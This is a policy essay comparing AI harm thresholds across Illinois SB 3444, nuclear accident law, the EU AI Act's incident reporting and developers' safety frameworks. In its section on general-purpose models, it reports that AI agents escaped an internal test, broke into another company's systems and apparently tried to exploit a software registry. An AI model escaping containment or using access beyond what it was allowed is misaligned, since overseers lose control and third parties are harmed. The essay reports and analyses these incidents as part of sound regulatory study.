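Suppose an AI agent runs a city's gas network without human supervision and raises the pressure until several buildings explode. Its developer tested it carelessly, but not recklessly, and published the required documents. Suppose also that the agent's conduct would be a crime of negligence if a human had done the same, and that courts award an average of $5 million for each person killed or seriously injured.

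With 99 casualties, ordinary liability applies. The victims still have to prove their case, but if they succeed the developer owes them $495 million. With 100 casualties it owes them nothing. If v is the average award and h the number of casualties, the developer's liability L is:

L(h) = v × h if h < 100

L(h) = 0 if h ≥ 100

This reverses the usual cliff, because the developer's liability grows with each casualty and then disappears.

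No sane company would injure a hundredth person to save $495 million, but its lawyers would certainly look for an existing victim who brought the total to 100. They would argue that a borderline injury was serious, and the victims' lawyers would have to argue that it was not. The bill does not define "serious injury", and it has no rule for a hundredth victim whose illness appears two years later, when a court may already have awarded damages to the other 99.

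The bill has no "single incident" wording either, so a court might add separate accidents together. If the same fault in a model caused two explosions with 60 casualties each, a combined total of 120 could deprive both groups of compensation. Adding small harms together usually brings more of them within a protective rule, but here it helps the company because crossing the threshold can remove its liability.

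People with minor injuries might find it easier to win damages than the families of the dead. Critical harm consists of deaths, serious injuries and very large property losses, so someone who sprained a wrist in the explosion could argue that the liability shield did not cover that claim. A court might well reject such an odd result, but nothing in the text clearly rules it out.

### Support, opposition and the rival bill

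OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. According to Tolomia, a spokesperson said the company supported approaches like this because they reduced the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. The bill fitted that aim because it would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. These arguments support common transparency rules, but a legislature could adopt such rules without limiting liability.

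Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The word "all" slightly overstates the shield, which did not cover reckless developers or smaller harms.

Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) describes a duty to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection, and a channel for companies or members of the public to report safety incidents. Cutinello, in The Daily Line, reports revenue thresholds of $25 million a year for chatbot developers and $500 million for frontier developers. Munis reports that SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.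 Injury to a single child would therefore have made a developer liable under SB 3261, whereas SB 3444 could have removed liability once casualties reached a hundred.

Legal scholars criticized the low standard of care in SB 3444. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. The bill would have required victims of a catastrophe to prove intent or recklessness, which Lior expected to be very hard in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University thought the publication duties were a very weak requirement in exchange for near-total protection from liability.

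In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the liability shield, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on that provision for an endorsement. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, which published parts of this testimony, also notes that the sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI had testified in favour of the bill, which makes its silence on the most consequential clause odd.

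The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's official bill history, *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote on it. By then, both companies had endorsed SB 315, which Transformer describes as a later form of SB 3261. SB 315 became law in Illinois in July 2026. It has no liability shield, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that it creates no private right of action, so anyone injured by a frontier model must still rely on other law to sue.

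### Losses that no company could pay

A better argument for limiting liability than those OpenAI gave is that liability beyond what a company can pay adds little deterrence. If an accident costs $500 billion and the company responsible is worth $50 billion, the victims can collect at most about $50 billion whatever the law provides, and paying that much would already bankrupt the company.

This is true of the very largest losses, but it does not justify a threshold of $1 billion. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had raised $65 billion, 65 times the threshold. A smaller developer might be unable to pay $1 billion, since the bill covered any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing for a model. But in bankruptcy that developer could still pay up to the value of what it owns, whereas SB 3444 would have reduced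 its payment to zero.

The difference affects which precautions are worth buying. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two equally priced safety measures. The first cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The second cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The table shows how much each measure would reduce expected liability per year, if the developer would be liable under ordinary law and both accidents are of a kind the bill covers.

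| Measure prevents | Company can pay in full | Company has only $10 billion | Company has the SB 3444 shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some $500 million accidents | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Some $20 billion accidents | $20 million | $10 million | $0 |

The second measure prevents four times as much expected harm. Without the shield, even a company with only $10 billion has a reason to choose it, although its incentive is half what it should be. With the shield, only the first measure saves the company money. Critics are therefore right that deterrence would be weakest where the harm is greatest, at least when the deterrence comes from lawsuits.

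Under the recklessness exception, a developer that knew about the $20 billion danger and ignored it might lose the shield. But recklessness usually means disregarding a known risk, so the exception would give developers another reason not to look for dangers. The tests in the published protocol would work against this, though each developer would have designed its own tests. Developers would also still have their reputations to protect, and their managers might face criminal charges.

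If the real problem is that companies can't pay, a legislature can require insurance or set up a fund. SB 3444 did neither. The United States dealt with the same problem in nuclear power by arranging the money in advance.

### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

The Price-Anderson Act governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. At the time of Three Mile Island, it provided $560 million per accident from private insurance, contributions by electric utilities and a government indemnity. It also capped total liability, so it too weakened deterrence against the worst accidents, but it gave victims a source of payment.

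Anyone harmed by a nuclear accident can sue, but may have to prove that the operator was negligent. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, finds that the accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the defendants cannot argue that they took proper care or that the claimant was partly to blame, and claimants have longer to sue. Claimants must still prove that the accident caused their injury or loss, and the amount of that injury or loss. A larger accident therefore makes it easier to recover damages, which is the opposite of how the threshold in SB 3444 works.

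The eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets two criteria, and an accident must meet both. The first concerns radiation outside the site. It is met if at least one person receives a dose above 20 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body or bone marrow, 60 rem to the skin, or 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ. It is also met if at least 100 square metres of land is contaminated above set levels.

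The second part requires substantial damage outside the site, in any one of these forms:

- five or more people die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material
- one person loses at least $2.5 million, or everyone together at least $5 million
- at least 50 people lose $5,000 or more each, and total losses reach $1 million

Each part of these rules can count some small harms or near misses, but the requirement to satisfy both parts can still exclude them. The first part counts doses that people "could have" received, so a cloud of radioactive gas over an empty field might qualify. It also treats "one or more related happenings" as a single event. In the second part, losses of any size count toward the $5 million total, and an accident that cost 200 households $5,000 each would meet the last test. However, a near miss usually fails the damage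 test, and widespread financial losses don't qualify unless at least one person's possible dose, or one patch of land, exceeds the limits.

### Why Three Mile Island did not qualify

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was severely damaged. Some radioactive material escaped, and the governor advised some people within five miles to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission called it the most serious nuclear accident to date at a licensed American facility, but its *Determination* (1980) found that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

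The radiation doses were too low to reach the limits. The NRC's staff estimated that no real person had received more than about 75 millirem (0.075 rem), which is less than one 250th of the whole-body limit. They also calculated the dose for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest. The limits were still 4 to 25 times higher than these upper estimates.

Lawyers for local residents proposed a still more extreme case, in which a child stayed downwind at the edge of the site for all 43 days of iodine releases. They argued that the child's thyroid dose would have reached the limit. The commissioners refused to rely on a situation that nobody could have been in. But because radiation estimates are uncertain, they did not insist on the exact figures and would have accepted a realistic estimate in the "tens of rems". Three Mile Island was far below even this slightly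 looser threshold.

The NRC made no finding on damages because the accident had already failed the first part of the test. The losses were probably large enough to meet the $5 million threshold. According to the NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000), the accident had led to more than $70 million in payments for damages and expenses by 2000. Most of that was for evacuation, and the criteria count the cost of appropriate protective action as damage.

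According to the regulations, the radiation limits are so low that an accident would be extremely unlikely to meet the damage criteria without exceeding them. The drafters had imagined a sudden, large release. They had not expected an accident like Three Mile Island, which caused a long emergency, an evacuation and a good deal of fear, with very little radiation outside the plant. Drafters of AI rules could make a similar mistake if they test for only one kind of harm and assume that the others will accompany it.

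### People with small claims

Without the finding, residents had to sue under ordinary state and federal law. To prove negligence, someone who had lost $2,000 in wages might have needed expert evidence about how the reactor was run, which would have cost far more than $2,000. Lawyers had brought class actions, which spread that cost over many claimants, but the operator could still contest its fault. If the radiation had been much worse, a person with the same $2,000 loss would not have needed to prove negligence.

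The practical damage to claimants was smaller than this suggests. By April 1980 they had already received compensation for most losses directly associated with the evacuation. The remaining claims concerned mental suffering, lower property values and lost business. For many of these, the amount and cause of the loss would have been hard to prove even with a favourable finding. Such a finding would have helped most where the main dispute was whether the operator had been negligent.

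The NRC considered changing the criteria in 1985. It proposed three alternatives, one of which would have added up small doses across the population. For damage to count as substantial, that option required a total of 100,000 person-rem within 50 miles, which could be reached by half a rem each to 200,000 people. It also required that at least one person at the edge of the site could have received a dose above a separate limit, which was 5 rem for the whole body, so widespread small doses alone would not have qualified.

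The NRC withdrew all three proposals in 2000. It objected to this option mainly because a 5-rem limit could cover releases unlikely to cause detectable injuries. A utility official had also warned that a lower threshold would raise premiums and might eventually make insurance unavailable. This concern is serious because the system relies on insurance to pay victims, but the NRC's account includes no figures to support the warning. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) criticized both the outcome and the delay. The advocacy group had asked for new criteria in July 1979 on behalf of five people who lived near the plant.

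## Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", and one death is enough to make an incident serious. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Two articles of the Act create a duty to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Both use the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). As of December 2026, only the Article 55 duty has much practical effect.

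### Four kinds of harm

A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The deadlines below come from Article 73, which sets one for death and another for harm to health.

| Harm | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
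| Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is "widespread" |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticized. A week in intensive care clearly counts as "serious harm to a person's health", but it is much less clear whether a chatbot user's worsening depression does. The developer also usually sees only the conversations, not the medical record.

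A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to count as a serious incident. If an AI system wrongly shut down a regional power grid for six hours, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible because engineers restored the grid, although a factory that lost a day's production might disagree. The same question would arise for each blackout if there were twelve in a year. Infrastructure disruption has the most demanding test of the listed harms but also the shortest reporting deadline, and two days may be too short to find out whether a disruption is permanent.

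Under the European Commission's draft guidance, the seriousness of property damage depends on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). For environmental harm, the guidance refers to existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. These criteria work for a warehouse fire but work badly for a billing error that takes €15 from each of two million customers, because each loss is trivial and easy to refund even though the total is €30 million. It is also debatable whether lost money counts as harm to property.

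### One death or more than 50

The twenty incidents in the earlier example, with 49 deaths each, all fell below a threshold of more than 50 deaths. Under the EU definition, all twenty are serious. For lethal harm, a threshold of one death makes a rule for adding incidents together largely unnecessary, because each fatal incident already counts on its own.

The comparison with California is a little unfair, because some of California's reporting rules require only one injury. The two regimes differ more in which kinds of event count. If a model recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, for example, the event probably fits none of California's four categories, but it meets the EU's severity test.

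A threshold of one death also burdens providers. When a model has hundreds of millions of users, someone will often have had a conversation with it shortly before dying. Each time the provider learns of such a death, it has to decide whether the model contributed.

### What "directly or indirectly" covers

Suppose a hospital's triage software ranks a patient with a heart attack as low priority, a nurse follows the ranking, and the patient dies in the waiting room. The software's error led to the death indirectly, through the nurse's decision. The initial error can be quite ordinary. Hunton, another law firm, lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour among the draft guidance's examples of an incident or malfunction.

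Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

The word "indirectly" allows for longer chains of causes, but it does not help when the chain is visible only in statistics. Suppose 10 million people use a companion chatbot, and 2,200 of them go to hospital each year after harming themselves, compared with about 2,000 in a similar group who don't use it. Chance alone would typically move the figure by about 45 (√2,000), so an excess of 200 is very unlikely to be luck. Suppose also that researchers have ruled out other differences between the groups.

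The provider has good evidence that its product sends about 200 people a year to hospital. But the chance that any one of the 2,200 patients was admitted because of the chatbot is, on average, only 1 in 11. A provider that assesses the patients one by one might find no "reasonable likelihood" in any case and report nothing. If it instead asks whether the chatbot has seriously harmed anyone, the answer is almost certainly yes.

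The Act refers to harm to "a person's health" and does not say that the provider must be able to identify the person, so the second approach is a possible reading, but the text does not require it. Gomez and colleagues had the same problem in their stress test, where they could not tell for any single interaction whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

### Who reports a high-risk system

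The provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. This authority is a national regulator that checks products on sale. A deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, must separately tell the provider.

The deadlines in the table are outer limits, and the provider must report immediately once it has found the link between the system and the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Failure to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins, while California's maximum is much lower.

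National authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. The Commission could therefore notice similar failures in different countries, but only if each was serious enough to report.

The Commission will have incomplete information about serious incidents. Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices and many companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only fundamental-rights incidents. If an AI diagnostic device contributes to a death, the manufacturer reports it under medical-device law, which also requires reports of worrying trends in smaller incidents.

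### General-purpose models

Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 55 sets no deadline in days. In its published reporting template, the Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

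The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers serious incidents in more detail, in the ninth commitment of its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organization, signatories send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They update it every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and they send a final report within 60 days after that. They also have to monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems to them.

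These monitoring duties make it harder for a company to stay ignorant of its own incidents, the danger in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The reports are also more useful than California's "short and plain statement", since they must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. An official could compare root causes across reports and find the same defect behind several incidents. But a company may comply with the Act without following the Code, and the Code can't change the Act's definition of a serious incident.

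That definition does not fit general-purpose models well. It refers to incidents involving an AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent, while Article 55 regulates the model inside the system. If an agent escapes from a laboratory's internal test, there may be no product on the market, so the company could dispute whether the Act applies.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude from the same event that governments need better rules on sharing information.

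*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Euractiv article, reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about a second case, which a Commission spokesperson confirmed. Independent security researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly, and notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

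The AI Office can also ask questions about events that nobody reported. It sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the questions cover how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. Such requests can reveal a pattern of small incidents that the reporting rule misses. But the AI Office first has to suspect something, and in the RubyGems case outside researchers made the incident public.

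### Near misses and repeated small harms

An incident is serious only if it actually leads to one of the listed harms, so the definition leaves out most near misses. If an AI controller at a chemical plant tries to open the wrong valve and an operator stops it in time, the provider does not have to report it.

Gomez and colleagues identify a partial exception for fundamental rights, because a company can infringe a legal obligation without causing any further harm. Suppose an agent copies a hospital's patient records and the developer deletes the copy before anyone reads it. No patient has been harmed, but the copying may still have broken data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The valve incident was much more dangerous, but no comparable obligation makes it reportable.

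The Act also has no general rule for deciding when many small events count as one serious incident, and it has providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk assess incidents one at a time. This is surprising because scale is central to how the Act treats these models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by harmful effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model through the products built on it.

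The Act comes closest to an aggregation rule in Article 73, which requires providers to report a "widespread infringement" within two days. The term covers breaches of EU law that harm, or are likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. Under one version of the test, the breaches must share common features and be committed by the same operator in at least three countries at the same time. This treats scattered events as one and can apply before harm occurs. But it requires a breach of the law, and its threshold is based on the number of countries rather than the number of people affected. It also doesn't extend the duty for general-purpose models, because Article 55 does not mention it.

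The Commission could go further in its guidance by reading the Act to cover a series of events. Its consultation draft (European Commission, 2025) aims to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible, and the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes a "series of events". Under this reading, providers of high-risk systems would have to consider related events together. The Commission would need separate guidance for general-purpose models, because the draft does not cover Article 55.

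### Testing for infringements of fundamental rights

Small harms spread across many people seem most likely to qualify under the fundamental-rights category. The definition requires harm to health, property or the environment to be "serious", but it does not require this of an infringement, so an infringement can qualify even if it harms each person very little. Guidance might still limit the category to grave cases, since the defined term is "serious incident".

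According to Gomez and colleagues, the category can work as a trigger only after someone lists the relevant obligations, decides what would infringe each one, and finds signs of infringement in the data that developers hold. This would be very hard for much of EU law, but it is more practical for discrimination, where a developer can at least compare outcomes between groups.

Suppose a hiring tool screens 50,000 job applicants in a year, 10,000 of them from ethnic minorities. It shortlists 20% of the majority applicants but only 17% of equally qualified minority applicants, so 300 fewer minority applicants are shortlisted than if the rates were equal. No employer is likely to notice, because one with 40 minority applicants would shortlist about seven of them instead of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

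The provider can pool the data from all the employers. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two rates would vary by chance, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 40,000 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 10,000) ≈ 0.4 percentage points

The gap of 3 points is about seven times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

This does not prove an infringement, because a practice that disadvantages one group can be lawful with a good enough justification. A sensible provider would therefore choose a trigger in advance, perhaps any gap that is above 2 points and at least three standard errors, and send every case that meets it to its lawyers. Putting the trigger in writing would also make it harder for the company to claim later that it was unaware of the problem.

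The test requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, allows more companies to process such data to detect bias, under strict conditions. It states that this permission does not oblige companies to look for bias in general-purpose models or in systems that are not high-risk.

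The same regulation adds a clearer obligation to test against. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, except where the provider has adequate safeguards. Regulators can apply this ban without deciding how much harm each image did.

The category can therefore cover diffuse harm that comes from breaking a rule. It does not cover a chatbot that makes a million people slightly lonelier, because no obvious obligation forbids that.

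### Which duties apply in December 2026

The July amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most requirements for high-risk systems but not the duties for general-purpose models. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause.

| Duty | Start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 reports on models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | In force, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
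| Article 73 reports on high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Formally in force, but with very little practical effect |
| Safety requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Safety requirements for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in force |

The legal status of Article 73 is confusing. The Omnibus did not postpone it, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records it as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August. But the Omnibus postponed the section of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk. It also kept a grace period for systems that reach the market before the high-risk requirements begin. Apart from its prohibitions and a 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities, the Act applies to these systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. The provider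 of a recruitment tool on sale today therefore appears to have no duty to report incidents under Article 73, even if the tool discriminates against thousands of people.

Under the grace period, a developer's obligations depend on when it first sells its system. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the cutoff date can keep selling the same design without additional obligations. A developer that first sells its recruitment tool on 1 December 2027 is exempt until it redesigns the tool, while a competitor that launches a day later has to comply in full. Researchers may well find that launches cluster just before the cutoff.

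Once Article 73 has practical effect, some of the reports it requires will go to the AI Office instead of national authorities. This applies to many high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and to systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. One office receiving all these reports will have a better chance of noticing repeated failures than regulators in 27 countries working separately.

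The European Commission missed the 2 August 2025 deadline that Article 73 set for its guidance on serious incidents. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft that September, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. No final version is easy to find, so providers should treat the draft's interpretations as provisional.

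The Commission must also publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers of high-risk systems should monitor them after sale. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for this monitoring, so it can offer only a voluntary one. The Commission could still use that template to ask providers to record near misses and count small failures with the same cause, which the definition of a serious incident does not require.

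## Severe harm in AI developers' own safety frameworks

AI developers began writing rules about severe harm before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework. In these frameworks, a severity threshold mainly helps the company decide which model abilities are dangerous enough to test for.

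### How the companies define severe harm

OpenAI has two frameworks with very different thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The risks it covers include a model's contribution to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property losses from a single incident.

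Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no figure for how severe a harm must be. This is version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. The company addresses SB 53's thresholds in separate documents.

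| Source of the definition | People | Money | Must it be a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for comparison | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property losses | Yes |
| OpenAI's governance framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property losses | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No |
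| Anthropic's policy | No figure | No figure | No |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is about 40 times California's for casualties and at least 200 times California's for economic damage. An attack that killed 300 people would be well above California's threshold but far below OpenAI's. OpenAI says the framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, but the framework's severity thresholds are less demanding than the law's.

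OpenAI's governance framework mentions only deaths, while California's SB 53 also counts serious injuries. A chemical attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 400 would meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's. This difference is probably loose drafting, since the framework also states that its term "systemic risk" includes everything SB 53 treats as catastrophic.

Anthropic's wording sets no cutoff at a particular number of deaths, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Two reasonable employees could disagree about whether an attack that killed 5,000 people would destabilize global systems. The policy's one benchmark is in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, a pandemic that killed millions.

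Google, Meta and xAI also have to plan for risks above California's threshold, whatever definitions their own frameworks use, because SB 53 applies to every large frontier developer.

### From a harm to a safeguard

A harm threshold affects a model's release only indirectly. The company first decides what harm it wants to prevent. It then works out how a model could help cause that harm, picks the ability that would matter most, and sets a capability threshold for it. Finally, it tests its models for that ability and adds safeguards to any that have it.

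OpenAI tracks its models' hacking ability because cyberattacks could cause harm on the scale that its Preparedness Framework describes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for this ability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model that OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company required stronger safeguards for it.

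The tests measure the ability only roughly. According to OpenAI's governance framework, a low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. After a high score, the company consults experts and runs more expensive tests. If it still can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, it may treat the model as if it had. With Astra, OpenAI paused work in August because of preliminary evidence, before it had reached a conclusion. Precautions therefore begin while the company is still unsure, which makes the threshold less abrupt.

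The first version of Anthropic's policy matched each capability level to required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The rewritten policy of February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise that Anthropic will follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases, for example if it has a highly capable model, a clear lead over competitors and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

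### Where small harms drop out

The minimum size of harm excludes most small harms first, and OpenAI's criteria for choosing which abilities to track exclude many of the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria, all of which an ability must meet. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

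Suppose a chatbot's bad advice about medicines contributes to 600 deaths a year across 40 countries, or 3,000 over five years. The Preparedness Framework has no single-incident rule, so this could arguably count as severe harm. But the ability to give medical advice would probably fail at least two of the framework's criteria, and failing one is enough to exclude it. Bad medical advice is not novel, and its effect on deaths is very hard to measure before release. The harm also builds up slowly, and OpenAI could correct the model once it noticed the problem.

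Testing before release has a similar effect. A tester can find out whether a model can plan a cyberattack by asking it to plan one. No comparable test shows what will happen when 300 million people ask it ordinary questions for a year, because the harm depends on who they are and what they do with the answers.

OpenAI's cyber tiers are a partial exception. The governance framework's definition of harm refers to a single incident, but the second of the three tiers covers models that can automate existing attacks and increase their volume. If criminals used such a model for 500 attacks that cost $2 million each, the total would be $1 billion, although no single attack would come near the threshold. The tier covers this danger because it is defined by what the model can do, regardless of how the damage is divided. The lowest tier is less reassuring because its examples include coordinated campaigns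 against multiple organizations, as long as the model only gives technical help with known methods.

Safeguards against severe harm can also prevent smaller harms that come from the same model abilities. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent works the same way whether the user wants to kill three people or 3,000. It does not prevent harms such as bad medical advice, which come from other abilities.

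### Persuasion and the usage policies

Persuasion is the clearest example of a diffuse risk that a developer stopped tracking. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service to restrict political campaigning and lobbying with its models, and monitor how people used the models after release.

OpenAI's governance framework has since brought manipulation back in a weaker form. It lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but gives it no tiers. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It's doubtful that the category covers a chatbot that slowly makes lonely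 people dependent on it, because that harm doesn't involve a coordinated campaign.

None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns persuasion. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, one is about sabotage by AI systems, and one is about automated research. Anthropic acknowledges that non-catastrophic risks are also important and leaves them to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the abilities it tracks when it released version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

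The companies' case for usage policies is fairly strong when the problem is deliberate misuse. A company that watches all its accounts can see that 400 of them are posting the same political message, which no test of the model would have shown. It can also act on a small harm without deciding whether the harm is catastrophic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published accounts of such misuse. OpenAI names particular groups in its reports and counts the accounts it banned, according to the Future of Life Institute. The public learns from these reports about many incidents far below any legal threshold, although each company chooses which ones to describe.

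The case is weaker for unintended harm. A usage policy restricts what customers may do, but a person who becomes dependent on a chatbot has broken no rule, so the company has to change the product instead. OpenAI did this when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. It acted quickly without a severity threshold, but no published threshold would have required it to act.

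### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Koessler and colleagues proposed that developers use both. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, set its capability thresholds accordingly, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two are related. Let N be the number of groups that try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack each year, s the share that get past its safeguards, and q the chance that a group with the model's full help succeeds. When the risk is small, the yearly probability R of at least one successful attack is approximately:

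R = N × s × q

Suppose a company wants R to be no more than 1 in 10,000. If 50 groups try each year and q is 1 in 1,000, then s can be at most 0.002, so the safeguards must stop at least 99.8% of the groups. If the model becomes more popular and 100 groups try, the safeguards must stop at least 99.9%. This change would not affect whether the model crosses a capability threshold, because that depends only on the model's ability, which here affects q.

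The weakness of the risk threshold is that nobody knows N or q with any precision. If q is really 1 in 100, the company is running ten times the risk it meant to accept. Koessler and colleagues would therefore base everyday decisions on abilities.

Some abilities are hard to define as well. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in both April and July 2026. One way for a model to meet it is to double the overall rate of AI progress. If effective computing power would grow 9-fold in a year without AI's help, doubling the rate means growing it 81-fold. A 70-fold increase would mean progress at about 1.9 times the normal rate, which falls short of the threshold. Anthropic would also have to judge how much of the increase came from automation, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

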